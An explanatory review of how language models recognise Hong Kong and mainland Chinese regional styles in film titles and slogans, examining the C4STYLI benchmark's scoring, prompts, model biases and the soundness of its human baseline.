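# How well language models recognise regional and dialectal styles, compared with human annotators

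## What does cultural awareness mean in a language model, and how is it tested?

Large language models are computer programs trained on very large collections of writing to produce text. Most of the languages in those collections vary by region. For instance, people in Beijing, Taipei and Hong Kong all write Chinese, but they use different words for some everyday things and different forms of many characters. A regional variety is the form a language takes in one place, including its words, grammar and conventions.

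Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers, to test how well models handle regional varieties of a language. They often call this ability cultural awareness, meaning that a model can recognise cultural differences in language and respond to them appropriately. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Probing Cultural Awareness in LLMs* for C4STYLI, their benchmark of film titles and advertising slogans from Hong Kong and mainland China.

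Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on culture in language models in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and found that none of the papers explicitly defined "culture". Researchers use proxies instead. A demographic proxy, such as region, religion or age, identifies a group of people, and a semantic proxy, such as food, identifies a subject on which groups differ. A benchmark that compares Hong Kong with the mainland therefore uses region as its proxy for culture and does not account for differences of age or class within each place.

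### Four layers of culture

Tests of cultural awareness measure at least four things, which Wang and colleagues arrange in a pyramid from the explicit to the implicit. The base is common ground, meaning facts and objects, such as what people in a region eat or wear. The second layer is linguistic proficiency, a command of the region's vocabulary, slang and dialect. The third is social values, which govern what people consider proper to say.

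Wang and colleagues call the top layer aesthetic stylistics. A plainer name is regional style, which means the way people in a region prefer to phrase something when several phrasings are correct. For example, the Hong Kong title of the film *King Arthur* means "King Invincible", although a literal translation would also have been good Chinese.

The pyramid sorts tests into layers. It does not establish that a model must master one layer before the next, and a good score on one layer is weak evidence about performance on the others. For example, a model may correctly answer questions about which dishes people eat in Hong Kong but misinterpret the slang on a menu.

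Many benchmarks mainly test knowledge of cultural facts, which *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) criticises as treating culture as trivia. The paper points out that Korean emails to a superior often open with a remark about the season or the weather. An email-writing test built around English habits would not check for this, and few people would think of email writing as a test of culture.

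### Knowledge, framing and adaptation

The pyramid sorts tests by the part of culture they cover. Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, sort them by what the model does. Their complaint is that researchers use "awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably, so that a high score on a quiz can pass for a much broader skill. They started from three theories of how people communicate across cultures, dropped the parts about motivation and attitude, and kept only behaviour that is visible in text. This left three levels:

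- Cultural awareness is accurate knowledge of a culture.
- Cultural sensitivity is the respectful framing of that knowledge, without treating one culture as the norm.
- Cultural competence is adaptation over several turns of a conversation.

Their example is a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague. Awareness lets the model draw on the relevant conventions. Sensitivity keeps it from presenting "Japanese workplaces value formality" as a rule for every office in the country. Competence shows only if the user later adds a detail that makes the first draft unsuitable and the model revises it.

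"Awareness" is narrower here than in the definition above, which also includes an appropriate response. Most tests of regional language consist of single questions, so they cannot measure competence in this sense. Nejadgholi and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy's underlying theories come largely from workplaces, education and postings abroad, and describe culture from the outside. This is a gap because some users are insiders, such as someone in Hong Kong who wants a slogan for a Hong Kong shop.

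A more radical proposal, from Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, is that the goal should be a model that can adapt to unfamiliar cultures, rather than one that stores knowledge about them. They adapt a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus knows nothing of life on land, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages between several pairs of friends and can soon impersonate any of them. When a new pair arrives with a different shared past, the octopus replies in the old patterns, and the newcomer finds the answers incoherent. Learning one more pair's patterns does not solve the problem, because another pair can always arrive. Cultures are similarly numerous, and they keep changing. The octopus needs to be able to detect that a pattern is new, keep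 the conversation going and learn quickly. Saha and colleagues call the equivalent ability in an AI system meta-cultural competence.

Saha and colleagues also show how one part of cultural awareness could be measured. A model should be uncertain when asked which side of the road people drive on, since about two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. Once the question names Kenya, the uncertainty should fall. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is zero when all the probability is on one answer, and 0.92 bits when the probability is split two thirds to one third. They tried 25 questions on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with and without the names of five countries. Naming the country lowered the entropy on only 24% of the questions for Iran and 48% for India and the United States. Accuracy followed a different pattern and was lowest for the United States.

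This is more a demonstration than a result, because it used one small model and 25 questions. The argument is also limited when it comes to vocabulary. A model that recognises that words vary by region can ask the user a sensible question, but it has to be given the Hong Kong word for "taxi" because it cannot deduce it.

### Why value surveys are less stable

Researchers usually test a model's social values with questionnaires written for people, then compare its answers with those of national populations. No answer is right or wrong. A rating of 4 out of 10 for the importance of God, for example, is only closer to the average in some countries than in others. The comparison means little unless the model gives roughly the same rating when researchers present the question slightly differently.

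Language models' answers to opinion questions often depend on how the questions are presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed only the presentation, reversing the order of the answer scale or asking for a number instead of the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts frequently exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. When the models were asked to answer as people from a particular country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. With an automatically optimised prompt, they were still 1.94 times as far.

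In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) compared the noise in models' survey answers with the differences between models. They put ten survey questions to twelve models. For each model and question, they measured how much the answer varied over ten repeated runs and how much it varied over 30 wordings of the instructions in three tones. The sum of these two spreads exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 valid cases (42%). A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on a widely used two-dimensional map of national values, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries.

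The test divides by the spread between models, so a question on which all the models roughly agree can fail even if each model is fairly consistent. Passing would show only that the questions are reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree, and not that they are valid, meaning that they measure culture.

Results can also depend on how a model's answers are generated. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared small models with survey respondents in several countries. One Mistral model, reasoning before each answer, differed from the American respondents by a mean squared difference of 0.022 when its answers came from repeated random sampling, and by 0.188 when the program always took the most probable next word. By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. This one setting therefore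 determines whether the model appears similar to a Western population or unlike any population in the survey.

Models answer questions with an answer key somewhat more consistently than questions about values and opinions. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, altered the wording and layout of both kinds of question for four families of models. The models gave their most frequent answer in an average of 84.9% of the variants on questions with fixed answers, including a set on cultural knowledge, and 78.7% on value and opinion questions. Changing the order of the options reduced consistency far more, to 48.5% and 32.8% respectively. Multiple-choice tests of regional language are vulnerable to the same problem.

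The questionnaire format may be part of the problem. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt made results vary by 9.3% on a value questionnaire, but by only 2.5% when the models had to choose an action in a concrete scenario.

### Scripts and written forms of Chinese

Chinese is a useful test case because researchers can isolate some of the differences between its regional varieties. The most visible difference is script. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan use Traditional ones. Software can convert between the two, so benchmark builders can remove script as a clue to where a text comes from.

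Converting text between Simplified and Traditional characters does not change its choice of words. *HKCanto-Eval* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "taxi", which is 出租車 in mainland China, 計程車 in Taiwan and 的士 in Hong Kong and Macau. These are different words even when all are written in Traditional characters, as they are here. A marker word is a word or character that, like these, indicates one region by itself.

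People in Hong Kong mainly speak Cantonese, which Mandarin speakers cannot understand without learning it. For formal purposes, they write Written Chinese, whose grammar and vocabulary resemble Mandarin. They also write Cantonese as they speak it, mostly on social media and in text messages, and this form is called written Cantonese. Linguists call such a division between a formal and an informal form diglossia. "They are not here" is 他們不在這裏 in Written Chinese and 佢哋唔喺度 in written Cantonese, and the two sentences share no characters. Formal Hong Kong texts can lack Cantonese grammar but still contain local words such as 的士 ("taxi"). Cheng and colleagues attribute these words to the region's separate legal, governmental and school systems.

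These differences can also be measured separately inside a model. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of expressions from five Chinese-speaking regions, compared a model's internal representations of informal sentences from each region. The statistical distance between Hong Kong and the other regions was 1.215 in the original script. Converting the sentences to Simplified characters reduced it to 0.75, and rewriting them in formal Chinese reduced it to 0.11. Script therefore accounts for part of the distance, and Cantonese wording and grammar account for somewhat more. However, a model can still answer incorrectly when the distance is short.

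### Recognition, comprehension and generation

In a recognition task, the model identifies which region a text comes from. For a sentence containing 的士, it should answer Hong Kong or Macau. In a comprehension task, it explains what a regional expression means in context, such as 的士 meaning taxi. In a generation task, it writes text in the style of a named region, and a reader might check whether characters in a story set in Hong Kong hail a 的士 or a 計程車.

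A model that succeeds at one task may fail at another. For example, it can identify the region a sentence comes from by recognising a single word, yet still misunderstand the sentence.

Tests of recognition and comprehension usually have an answer key, but tests of generation do not, because many different texts could be suitable. Researchers therefore need human judges or a second program to rate the output. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *ExCAM* that benchmarks of this kind are scarce. They built an automatic measure that finds, rates and explains cultural errors in free text.

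### How researchers score the answers

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. It can mislead badly. Take an invented test with 20 texts from Hong Kong and 80 from the mainland, and a classifier (a program that assigns labels) that labels nearly everything as mainland:

| True origin | Labelled Hong Kong | Labelled mainland | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong (20 texts) | 2 | 18 | 10% |
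| Mainland (80 texts) | 0 | 80 | 100% |

The classifier's overall accuracy is 82%, but it does poorly on some regions. Recall for a region is the share of its texts that the classifier assigns to it correctly. Macro recall, which averages these shares counting each region equally, is 55%.

Precision is the share of texts labelled Hong Kong that really come from there. Here it is 100%, since both texts with that label are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. For Hong Kong it is 18%, and the average of the two regions' F1 scores is 54%.

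Every score should also be compared with chance, the result that blind guessing would produce. With two regions, chance is 50% for macro recall, so the classifier above is barely better than guessing. A program that always answered "mainland" would reach 80% accuracy. Real models sometimes behave like this. On film titles in C4STYLI, Google's Gemma 3 12B had a recall of 99.1% for the mainland and 8.3% for Hong Kong.

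The score expected from random guessing also depends on the scoring rule. Zheng and colleagues allow several correct options per question and accept an answer only if the model selects exactly the right set. Four options allow 15 different selections, so a random selection would be right about 7% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question.

All of these scores require a correct answer. Oh and colleagues object that accuracy and F1 therefore penalise legitimate variation. The objection is strongest for regional style, where a phrase may suit two regions equally well but the answer key lists only one.

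Researchers check how clear-cut the labels are by measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people independently give the same label, corrected for chance. The correction is needed because two people who each labelled 90% of the texts "mainland" at random would still agree 82% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure for three or more annotators, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In RegioZH, three experts decided whether to keep, revise or remove each of 2,750 candidate questions. Their observed agreement was 0.881, against 0.500 expected by chance, so kappa was (0.881 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.762. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that is based on disagreement and can handle missing labels. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

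Annotators can share a mistake, so high agreement does not make the labels right. The human baseline is separate from agreement and is the score people get on the same items the models are given.

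## Can models tell Hong Kong texts from mainland Chinese ones?

Wang and colleagues tested this by showing 18 language models a Chinese film title or advertising slogan from C4STYLI and asking whether its style was closer to Hong Kong's or the mainland's. The best model score was about 0.8 on both kinds of text, while people scored about 0.9. The cause of this gap is hard to establish because the instructions with each question described the two styles in terms that do not fit many individual texts.

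### Why film titles and slogans?

Hollywood films often have one Chinese title in Hong Kong and another on the mainland. Because both titles name the same film, the subject is constant and the phrasing varies with regional style. For example, the mainland title of *Sleepless in Seattle* mentions both Seattle and the sleepless night, while the Hong Kong title, 緣份的天空 (roughly "Sky of Destiny"), mentions neither.

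Film titles also give translators few characters to work with. Tsoi (2022) compared the Chinese titles of 2,472 Hollywood films from 1989 to 2018 in *Translation of Hollywood Film Titles*. They averaged 4.88 characters on the mainland and 5.22 in Hong Kong. A title has to inform people about the film, advertise it and sound attractive. A translator who cannot do all three has to decide which matters most, and those decisions can differ by region.

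Advertising slogans are written under similar demands, though they are usually longer. Wang and colleagues collected the 1,530 pairs of film titles and 2,837 slogans in C4STYLI from public websites and other public material. The slogans, unlike the titles, are not paired across regions. About 70% come from Hong Kong, so most of the Hong Kong slogans cannot have a mainland counterpart, and slogans from the two regions may differ in brand and product as well as style.

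Wang and colleagues scrambled the titles' script because the script would have revealed where each title came from, and they warned the models in the prompt not to rely on it.

### How different are the two styles?

Wang and colleagues measured how far each Chinese title was from the English original. The average distance was 0.617 for Hong Kong and 0.447 for the mainland, so Hong Kong translators translate more freely. English also makes up 12.36% of the tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes) in Hong Kong texts, compared with 1.47% in mainland texts. Both differences have narrowed over time.

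Tsoi's comparison also supports this. Mainland translators tended to reproduce the sound of names, while Hong Kong translators usually replaced them. *Nights in Rodanthe* became "Love on Rodanthe Island" on the mainland and "The Last First Love" in Hong Kong. Tsoi argues mostly from worked examples and does not count how often each region used each method, so the study illustrates the difference but gives little indication of its size.

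Some Hong Kong titles also contain words that let a reader identify them without any sense of style. The Hong Kong title of *The 40-Year-Old Virgin* includes 戇居, a rude Cantonese word for "stupid". In a large collection of texts from several Chinese-speaking communities, 98.97% of the uses of this word between 1995 and 2019 came from Hong Kong. Because it contains this marker word, the title tests linguistic proficiency in the pyramid of cultural layers, while "The Last First Love" tests regional style.

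Regulation also explains part of the difference. According to Tsoi, mainland authorities have banned sexually explicit language, vulgar slang and the mixing of English and Chinese in mainstream media. A mainland title may therefore be restrained because a regulator required it, regardless of what the translator or audience preferred. Tsoi expected Hong Kong titles to move towards mainland practice as political and economic ties grew closer and as Hong Kong tightened its film censorship in 2021. The narrowing in C4STYLI is consistent with that prediction but does not show that censorship caused it.

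### What the models saw

For each film, the prompt gave the model one Chinese title to label, along with the English title and plot summaries in English and Chinese. Slogans came with the brand name and information about the product and the year. The model then had to say whether the text was mainland or Hong Kong in style, state its confidence and explain its reasoning.

This extra information allows shortcuts, because a model can label a text correctly using factual knowledge, which belongs to the bottom layer of the pyramid. For example, its training data may include the official Hong Kong title of *Sleepless in Seattle*, or the fact that a company advertises mainly in Hong Kong, which could be enough to label the company's slogan. Memorisation is less likely to help with films released after the training data ends.

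Wang and colleagues averaged the results from four versions of each prompt. Two of these included three labelled examples. The paper also labels each version as Mandarin or Cantonese, but the published "Cantonese" prompts are in Written Chinese with Traditional characters and have none of the grammar of written Cantonese. The comparison therefore shows how models respond to a change of script, not how they would respond to instructions in Cantonese.

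Accuracy varied moderately across the versions, by an average of 0.039. The largest variation was 0.110, for SenseChat-5-Cantonese on slogans. Most models did best with Simplified characters and no examples.

### How well did the models do?

Two people labelled the same texts to provide the human baseline. The best model fell about ten points short of it on both kinds of text:

| | Film titles | Slogans |
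|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.897 | 0.933 |
| Best model | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Difference | 0.098 | 0.102 |

Models consistently scored higher on slogans than on titles. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to length, since longer texts offer more clues, and add that people can recognise a style reliably even in very short texts. However, the human score fell by 0.036 from slogans to titles and the best model score by 0.032, so the best scores do not suggest that short texts are a particular weakness of models. Short texts may be harder for weaker models, but the brand names in the slogan prompts may also have made slogans easier.

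The 18 entries cover six model families: two models from OpenAI, two versions of Meta's Llama 3, three of Google's Gemma 3, seven of Alibaba's Qwen, two models from the Hong Kong-based company SenseTime, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning before the answer. Models trained mainly on Chinese generally did better than those trained mainly on English.

Models trained on more Cantonese did not consistently do better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the available Cantonese datasets are too small and too unreliably labelled, and that written and spoken Cantonese differ too much. The evidence is thin, because both Cantonese-oriented models come from SenseTime and may differ from the others in many other ways. Cantonese may also help little on this test, since some Hong Kong titles, such as those of *King Arthur* and *Sleepless in Seattle*, contain no Cantonese grammar.

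These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of the group, appeared in late 2025. The release dates in the paper's appendix are unreliable because some are actually the dates when training data ends. For example, the appendix lists June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which is when their training data ends, but OpenAI released both in April 2025.

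### Do the models favour one region?

Gemma 3 12B answered "mainland" for about 95% of the titles, so its recall was 0.991 for mainland titles but only 0.083 for Hong Kong ones. Its accuracy of 0.547 does not show this imbalance, and on its own looks like the result of guessing.

Wang and colleagues report that models tend to mistake mainland titles for Hong Kong ones, and Hong Kong slogans for mainland ones. Their results support the claim about slogans much better than the one about titles. On slogans, recall was higher for the mainland in 17 of the 18 entries. On titles, it was higher for Hong Kong in only 11 of 18, and for Gemma 3 12B it was much higher for the mainland.

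If each model's preference were a coin toss, at least 11 of 18 models would favour Hong Kong about 24% of the time, and at least 17 of 18 would favour the mainland less than 0.01% of the time. These probabilities are only a rough guide, because models from the same family share much of their training and are not independent. Even so, the preference on titles is better described as varying by model.

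### An unexplained imbalance in the slogans

The slogan results also contain a puzzle about the test set. Accuracy is an average of the two recalls, weighted by the number of texts from each region. If *h* is the share of texts from Hong Kong, then:

accuracy = *h* × Hong Kong recall + (1 − *h*) × mainland recall

When all three scores are known, the equation gives *h*. For Gemma 3 12B on titles, *h* is (0.991 − 0.547) / (0.991 − 0.083), or 49%, as one would expect from a collection of pairs. On slogans, *h* is about 40%, although about 70% of the slogans in the full dataset come from Hong Kong.

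Wang and colleagues set aside part of the data for training, which may have changed the mix of the remaining slogans, but the reason for the discrepancy is unresolved. The discrepancy matters because nearly all the models recognised mainland slogans better, so their accuracy depends on the mix. For example, a model with a recall of 0.9 for mainland slogans and 0.7 for Hong Kong ones would have an accuracy of 0.82 on a test set that was 40% Hong Kong, but 0.76 on one that was 70% Hong Kong. Its recall for each region would be the same on both sets, so recall is the safer figure to compare.

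### Why did the models make mistakes?

Wang and colleagues found three main sources of error. Some texts were ambiguous even for people. On titles, the models relied on a crude rule that literal translations come from the mainland and free ones from Hong Kong. On slogans, they failed to recognise Hong Kong humour and rhetoric, and attributed anything abstract or grand to the mainland.

The last two explanations have a problem, which is that the prompts contained the same rules. Before asking for an answer, Wang and colleagues described the two styles to the models roughly as follows:

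| | Mainland | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Film titles | Word-for-word or nearly so; tied to the original title; formal, with some emotional appeal | Heavily rewritten; tied to the plot or mood; colloquial and dramatic |
| Slogans | Clear and complete; formal, with idioms, four-character phrases and parallel structures; fairly abstract | Inventive; colloquial, with Cantonese, English and puns; built on concrete scenes |

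The prompts also required the models to cite these features in their explanations. A model that called a title literal and therefore mainland was following its instructions, so its explanation is weak evidence that it had learned this stereotype before it was prompted.

One of the paper's main examples is a 2025 Hong Kong investment fund advertisement that asks 進退之間,如何攻守兼利? ("Between advancing and retreating, how can one achieve both growth and protection?"). Wang and colleagues see a playful use of military imagery that is typical of Hong Kong advertising, and report that every model labelled such cases as mainland. But "mainland" was a reasonable answer by the description in the prompt, because the slogan is formal, contains no Cantonese or English, and is built from the four-character phrases 進退之間 and 攻守兼利.

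Something similar may have happened with the Hong Kong title of *Ready Player One*, which means "Challenger 1". One model labelled it as mainland. Wang and colleagues object that the title reflects the story, as Hong Kong titles often do. But it is also short and keeps a number from the original, so a model told to associate closeness to the original with the mainland could easily mislabel it.

The models were prompted to weigh four features together, so a model that considered only literalness was not fully following the prompt. But for titles, two of the four features concern how closely the translation follows the original. Asking the question without the descriptions would show how much of the pattern comes from the models themselves. The four versions of the prompt varied only the script and the examples, so they cannot be used to measure this.

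A third example is the Hong Kong title of the film *Alpha*, which means "Taming the Wolf". One model called it a creative Hong Kong adaptation when the prompt was in Simplified characters, but a literal translation when the prompt was in Traditional characters. The descriptions were the same in both scripts, so they cannot explain the change. Chance might explain it, because the models chose their words partly at random (at a sampling temperature of 0.7) and could give different answers to the same prompt. Repeated runs in each script would be needed to show that the script was responsible.

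### How reliable is the rule about literal titles?

The rule captures a real tendency but predicts individual titles poorly. Wong, Amini and Alipour (2023), in *Genre and Translation Style in Chinese Translation of Hollywood Blockbuster Movie Titles*, classified 150 mainland and 150 Hong Kong titles of successful action, adventure and horror films. The row labels in their results table appear to be off by one line, since the totals make sense once the labels are moved back. With that correction, 81 mainland titles (54%) and 67 Hong Kong titles (45%) stayed close to the original, either translating it literally or reproducing its sound.

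Someone who labelled every close translation "mainland" and every other title "Hong Kong" would therefore be right about 81 mainland titles and 83 Hong Kong ones. That is 164 out of 300, or 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Genre made a larger difference than region. Translations stayed close to the original for 62% of adventure titles and 57% of action titles, but only 27% of horror titles. Adventure films are often named after characters, whose names translators can reproduce by sound, while horror titles more often rely on cultural references or vague terms. A model that applied the rule strictly would tend to assign horror films to Hong Kong and adventure films to the mainland, wherever the titles came from.

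These counts may understate the difference between the regions. Wong and colleagues sorted titles into a few categories and did not measure how free each translation was. Two of their example Hong Kong titles are in Simplified characters, so some mainland titles may have ended up in the Hong Kong list. The greater average distance of Hong Kong titles in C4STYLI is compatible with these results, because two groups can differ on average and still overlap so much that the average is a poor guide to any one title.

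Wong and colleagues also found habits that the prompts did not mention. Mainland translators sometimes replaced a film's subtitle with a number, so *Captain America: Civil War* became "Captain America 3". Hong Kong translators sometimes added Cantonese, such as the colloquial word 升呢 ("level up") in the title of *Jumanji: The Next Level*. Such habits could identify a title's origin when literalness does not, although the Cantonese word is again a marker word.

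### How many texts are ambiguous?

Some film titles have no stylistic features that would let a person or a model identify their region. For example, Tsoi lists *Easy A* with the same Chinese title in both regions, "Scandal Plan", apart from a variant form of one character.

Wang and colleagues count 17 titles and 30 slogans as ambiguous in this sense. One of the slogans, from the health supplement company Ausupreme, means "Safeguarding Your Health, Ausupreme" and would suit either place. Both numbers are about 1% or less of the full dataset, but they would be a larger share of any smaller test set. The annotators who provided the human baseline misclassified roughly 10% of the titles and 7% of the slogans, so either more texts are ambiguous than Wang and colleagues counted or the annotators had other difficulties.

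The texts counted as ambiguous are not all alike, either. The mainland title of *Mickey 17* means "Number 17", and the Hong Kong title means "Mickey 17". Wang and colleagues treat the two as nearly the same in style, but the Hong Kong title is more literal because it keeps the character's name. A model that followed the description in the prompt would probably assign both titles to the wrong region.

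Most of the ambiguous titles belong to films from around 2025. If the two regions' titles keep becoming more alike, a test made from new films will be harder for both people and models, so a lower score would not necessarily mean that a model had become worse at recognising regional style.

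## How sound is the comparison with human annotators?

The two human participants in C4STYLI scored about 0.9 on film titles and slogans, roughly ten points above the best model. How much this gap means depends on who the participants were and whether they took the same test as the models. RegioZH also reports human scores but does not explain where they came from.

### What does an alpha of 0.613 show?

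Wang and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.613 between their two participants and call this substantial agreement. That label matches the scale Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. By his standard, 0.613 is too low even for a tentative conclusion.

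However, Krippendorff's thresholds are for studies in which people's labels are the data. In C4STYLI, the correct answer is the region where a text was published, so disagreement between the participants does not make the answer key less reliable.

A low alpha is also what one should expect here. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two people are each right 90% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and label equal numbers of texts from two regions. They are both right on 81% of the texts and both wrong on 1%. With only two possible labels, they agree in both cases, so they agree on 82% and disagree on 18%. Chance disagreement is 50%, which gives:

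alpha = 1 − 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.64

The reported 0.613 is close to this, so it is compatible with the human accuracy of 0.897 on titles.

The reported alpha does not fit the slogan scores. If 0.933 is the average of the two participants' scores, their error rates add up to 13.4%, so they disagreed on at most 13.4% of the slogans. Alpha would then be at least 0.73 for slogans, and at least about 0.64 for titles and slogans combined. Either the reported alpha is for titles alone, or the human scores are not plain averages of two people's results.

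### How well can two people represent everyone else?

The two annotators' results show that the titles contain enough information for someone to place about 90% of them correctly, and no model reached that accuracy. But two people are too few to show how well residents of Hong Kong or the mainland do in general.

If the two participants' scores on titles were only four points apart, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average person's score would still extend about 25 points in each direction, because two scores give almost no information about how much people vary. The actual gap could be much larger. Scores of 0.99 and 0.80 would produce the reported average and an alpha of about 0.6, and the lower-scoring participant would be level with the best model. The paper gives no individual scores that would rule this out.

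In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) criticise comparisons of this kind, including a claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images when only one person had taken the test. They recommend reporting how much people vary, for example with a standard deviation. For their own demonstration, they had people and a program learn to recognise unfamiliar objects, analysing results from 134 participants and collecting 50 responses to each question.

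Language researchers have also built larger baselines. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) used 480 native speakers, 40 per language, and replaced 39 people who failed attention checks, left answers incomplete or responded implausibly fast or slowly. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a Slovene test of implied meaning, relied only on volunteers recruited through social media, but collected at least six answers to each of its 300 questions.

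With more people, researchers also have to choose how to combine the answers. The Slovene project scored each person separately, then scored six complete sets of answers assembled from different people. Both methods gave about 0.85. A majority vote can give a very different result. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 99% of the time. A baseline built from votes therefore measures the group's performance, and a model that falls short of it may still outperform every member.

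### Who should take the test?

Wang and colleagues recruited 12 annotators, six from Hong Kong and six from the mainland, and selected them for their familiarity with the language and culture of both regions. They do not say whether the two people who took the recognition test were from this group. If they were, the human baseline comes from people with unusual knowledge. A typical Hong Kong resident may know local advertising well but have seen few mainland slogans, and would probably do worse.

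Experts are a reasonable choice for testing whether the texts can be told apart at all, but a poor one for testing whether models understand regional style as well as ordinary residents do. Cowley and colleagues accept either novices or experts, as long as researchers choose them to suit the question and report their experience. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For C4STYLI, that would mean sampling Hong Kong and the mainland separately, since the two populations may differ in how well they know each other's style.

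### Did people and models take the same test?

People can take the same shortcuts as models by remembering a film's title or knowing where a brand advertises. Someone who saw *Sleepless in Seattle* in a Hong Kong cinema, for example, does not need to recognise the style of its title.

It is unclear whether people or models benefit more from prior familiarity. Cowley and colleagues avoided the problem by using computer-generated objects that nobody had seen before. Researchers could do something similar for regional style by commissioning new titles from translators in each region, or at least ask participants which films they already knew.

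The participants and the models may also have received different instructions. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the participants saw the background information and style descriptions in the models' prompts. People who saw only the Chinese text would have had less information than the models, but a misleading description could not have affected their answers. To avoid such differences, *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about when to follow rules, gave people the same instructions as the models and changed only how they entered their answers.

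Using only the best of the four prompt versions would have raised the models' scores, but generally not by enough to close a ten-point gap.

The choice of questions can matter more than the prompt. In the experiment by Cowley and colleagues, people did slightly better than the program on easy questions about objects they had seen five examples of (94.6% against 92.7%), but worse on hard questions about such objects (71.9% against 79.6%). A test with a different share of hard questions could therefore reverse the ranking.

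In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found related flaws in well-known English benchmarks on which models had outscored people. For most tasks in the SuperGLUE collection, researchers had estimated human performance from 100 questions, while the models answered the full test. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour, which may have lowered the human score. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the models were superhuman, but that the existing results could not show that people were still better either. A weak human baseline can be too high or too low, and this also applies to C4STYLI, where people scored higher than the models.

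### What if a text belongs to both regions?

Research on Arabic dialects has long dealt with texts that are labelled with only one region but would be natural in several. *Arabic Dialect Identification in the Wild* (2020) examined the mistakes of a program that assigned tweets to countries. One tweet, "This tweet is modified in Photoshop", was equally valid in Egyptian and Sudanese Arabic. The program most often confused the dialects of the Gulf countries, and some tweets from those countries could have come from any of them.

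Such texts limit the score that anyone can achieve. Suppose a fifth of the texts in a two-region test are equally natural in both regions, but the key lists only the region where each was found. Someone who knew both varieties perfectly would have to guess on those texts and would score about 90%. *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023) points out that finding the real maximum for its data would require native speakers from all 18 countries covered to check every sentence independently. It also reports difficulty recruiting speakers from all of them.

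The human errors in C4STYLI outnumber the texts that Wang and colleagues counted as ambiguous. The alpha, if it describes the titles, gives some indirect evidence that ambiguity doesn't explain most of these errors. If the participants had made mistakes only on titles that left both of them guessing, they would have disagreed on about 10% of all titles, and alpha would have been about 0.79. An alpha of 0.613 implies that they disagreed on about 19% and were both wrong on only about 0.6%. Most mistakes were therefore made by only one of the two participants, which suggests gaps in that person's knowledge or attention more than titles that nobody could place.

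The evidence is not conclusive, because two people with opposite habits would also rarely make the same mistake. If one chose Hong Kong whenever in doubt and the other chose the mainland, they would disagree on every ambiguous title. An option to answer "unclear" would help separate these cases. Wang and colleagues offered this option when annotators judged texts written by models, but they describe the recognition test as a choice between two regions.

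The answer key also does not quite match the question. Wang and colleagues asked which region's style a text was closer to, but scored the answer by where the text was published. If a Hong Kong company publishes a slogan in a mainland style, a reader who correctly identifies that style is marked wrong.

In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured how often people disagree with answer keys. They asked 117 people a sample of questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, humour and moral judgement. On average, people's answers matched the key 69.7% of the time. When people had to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, their answers matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

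Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of a model's answers with that of people's answers. If 60% of readers associate a slogan with Hong Kong and 40% with the mainland, a model that splits its answers evenly would be closer to people than one that always gives the same answer. This method suits regional style better than vocabulary. Most of the nine benchmarks concern matters of judgement, whereas a question about what a local word means usually has a correct answer.

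### Where did RegioZH's human scores come from?

People scored between 78.1% and 85.6% on RegioZH, depending on the region. Zheng and colleagues describe the three annotators per region who wrote the questions and the three experts who checked them, but not the people who took the test. The experts' agreement (kappa = 0.762) doesn't apply to the human scores.

The human scores appear to rest on one answer per question, either from one person or from a group that voted. The evidence is in the reported standard errors, which depend on the score and the number of answers. For Hong Kong, a score of 81.5% on 520 answers gives a standard error of 1.7 points, which is the reported figure, and the other four regions fit equally well. The standard errors therefore reflect the limited number of questions and leave out any variation between people.

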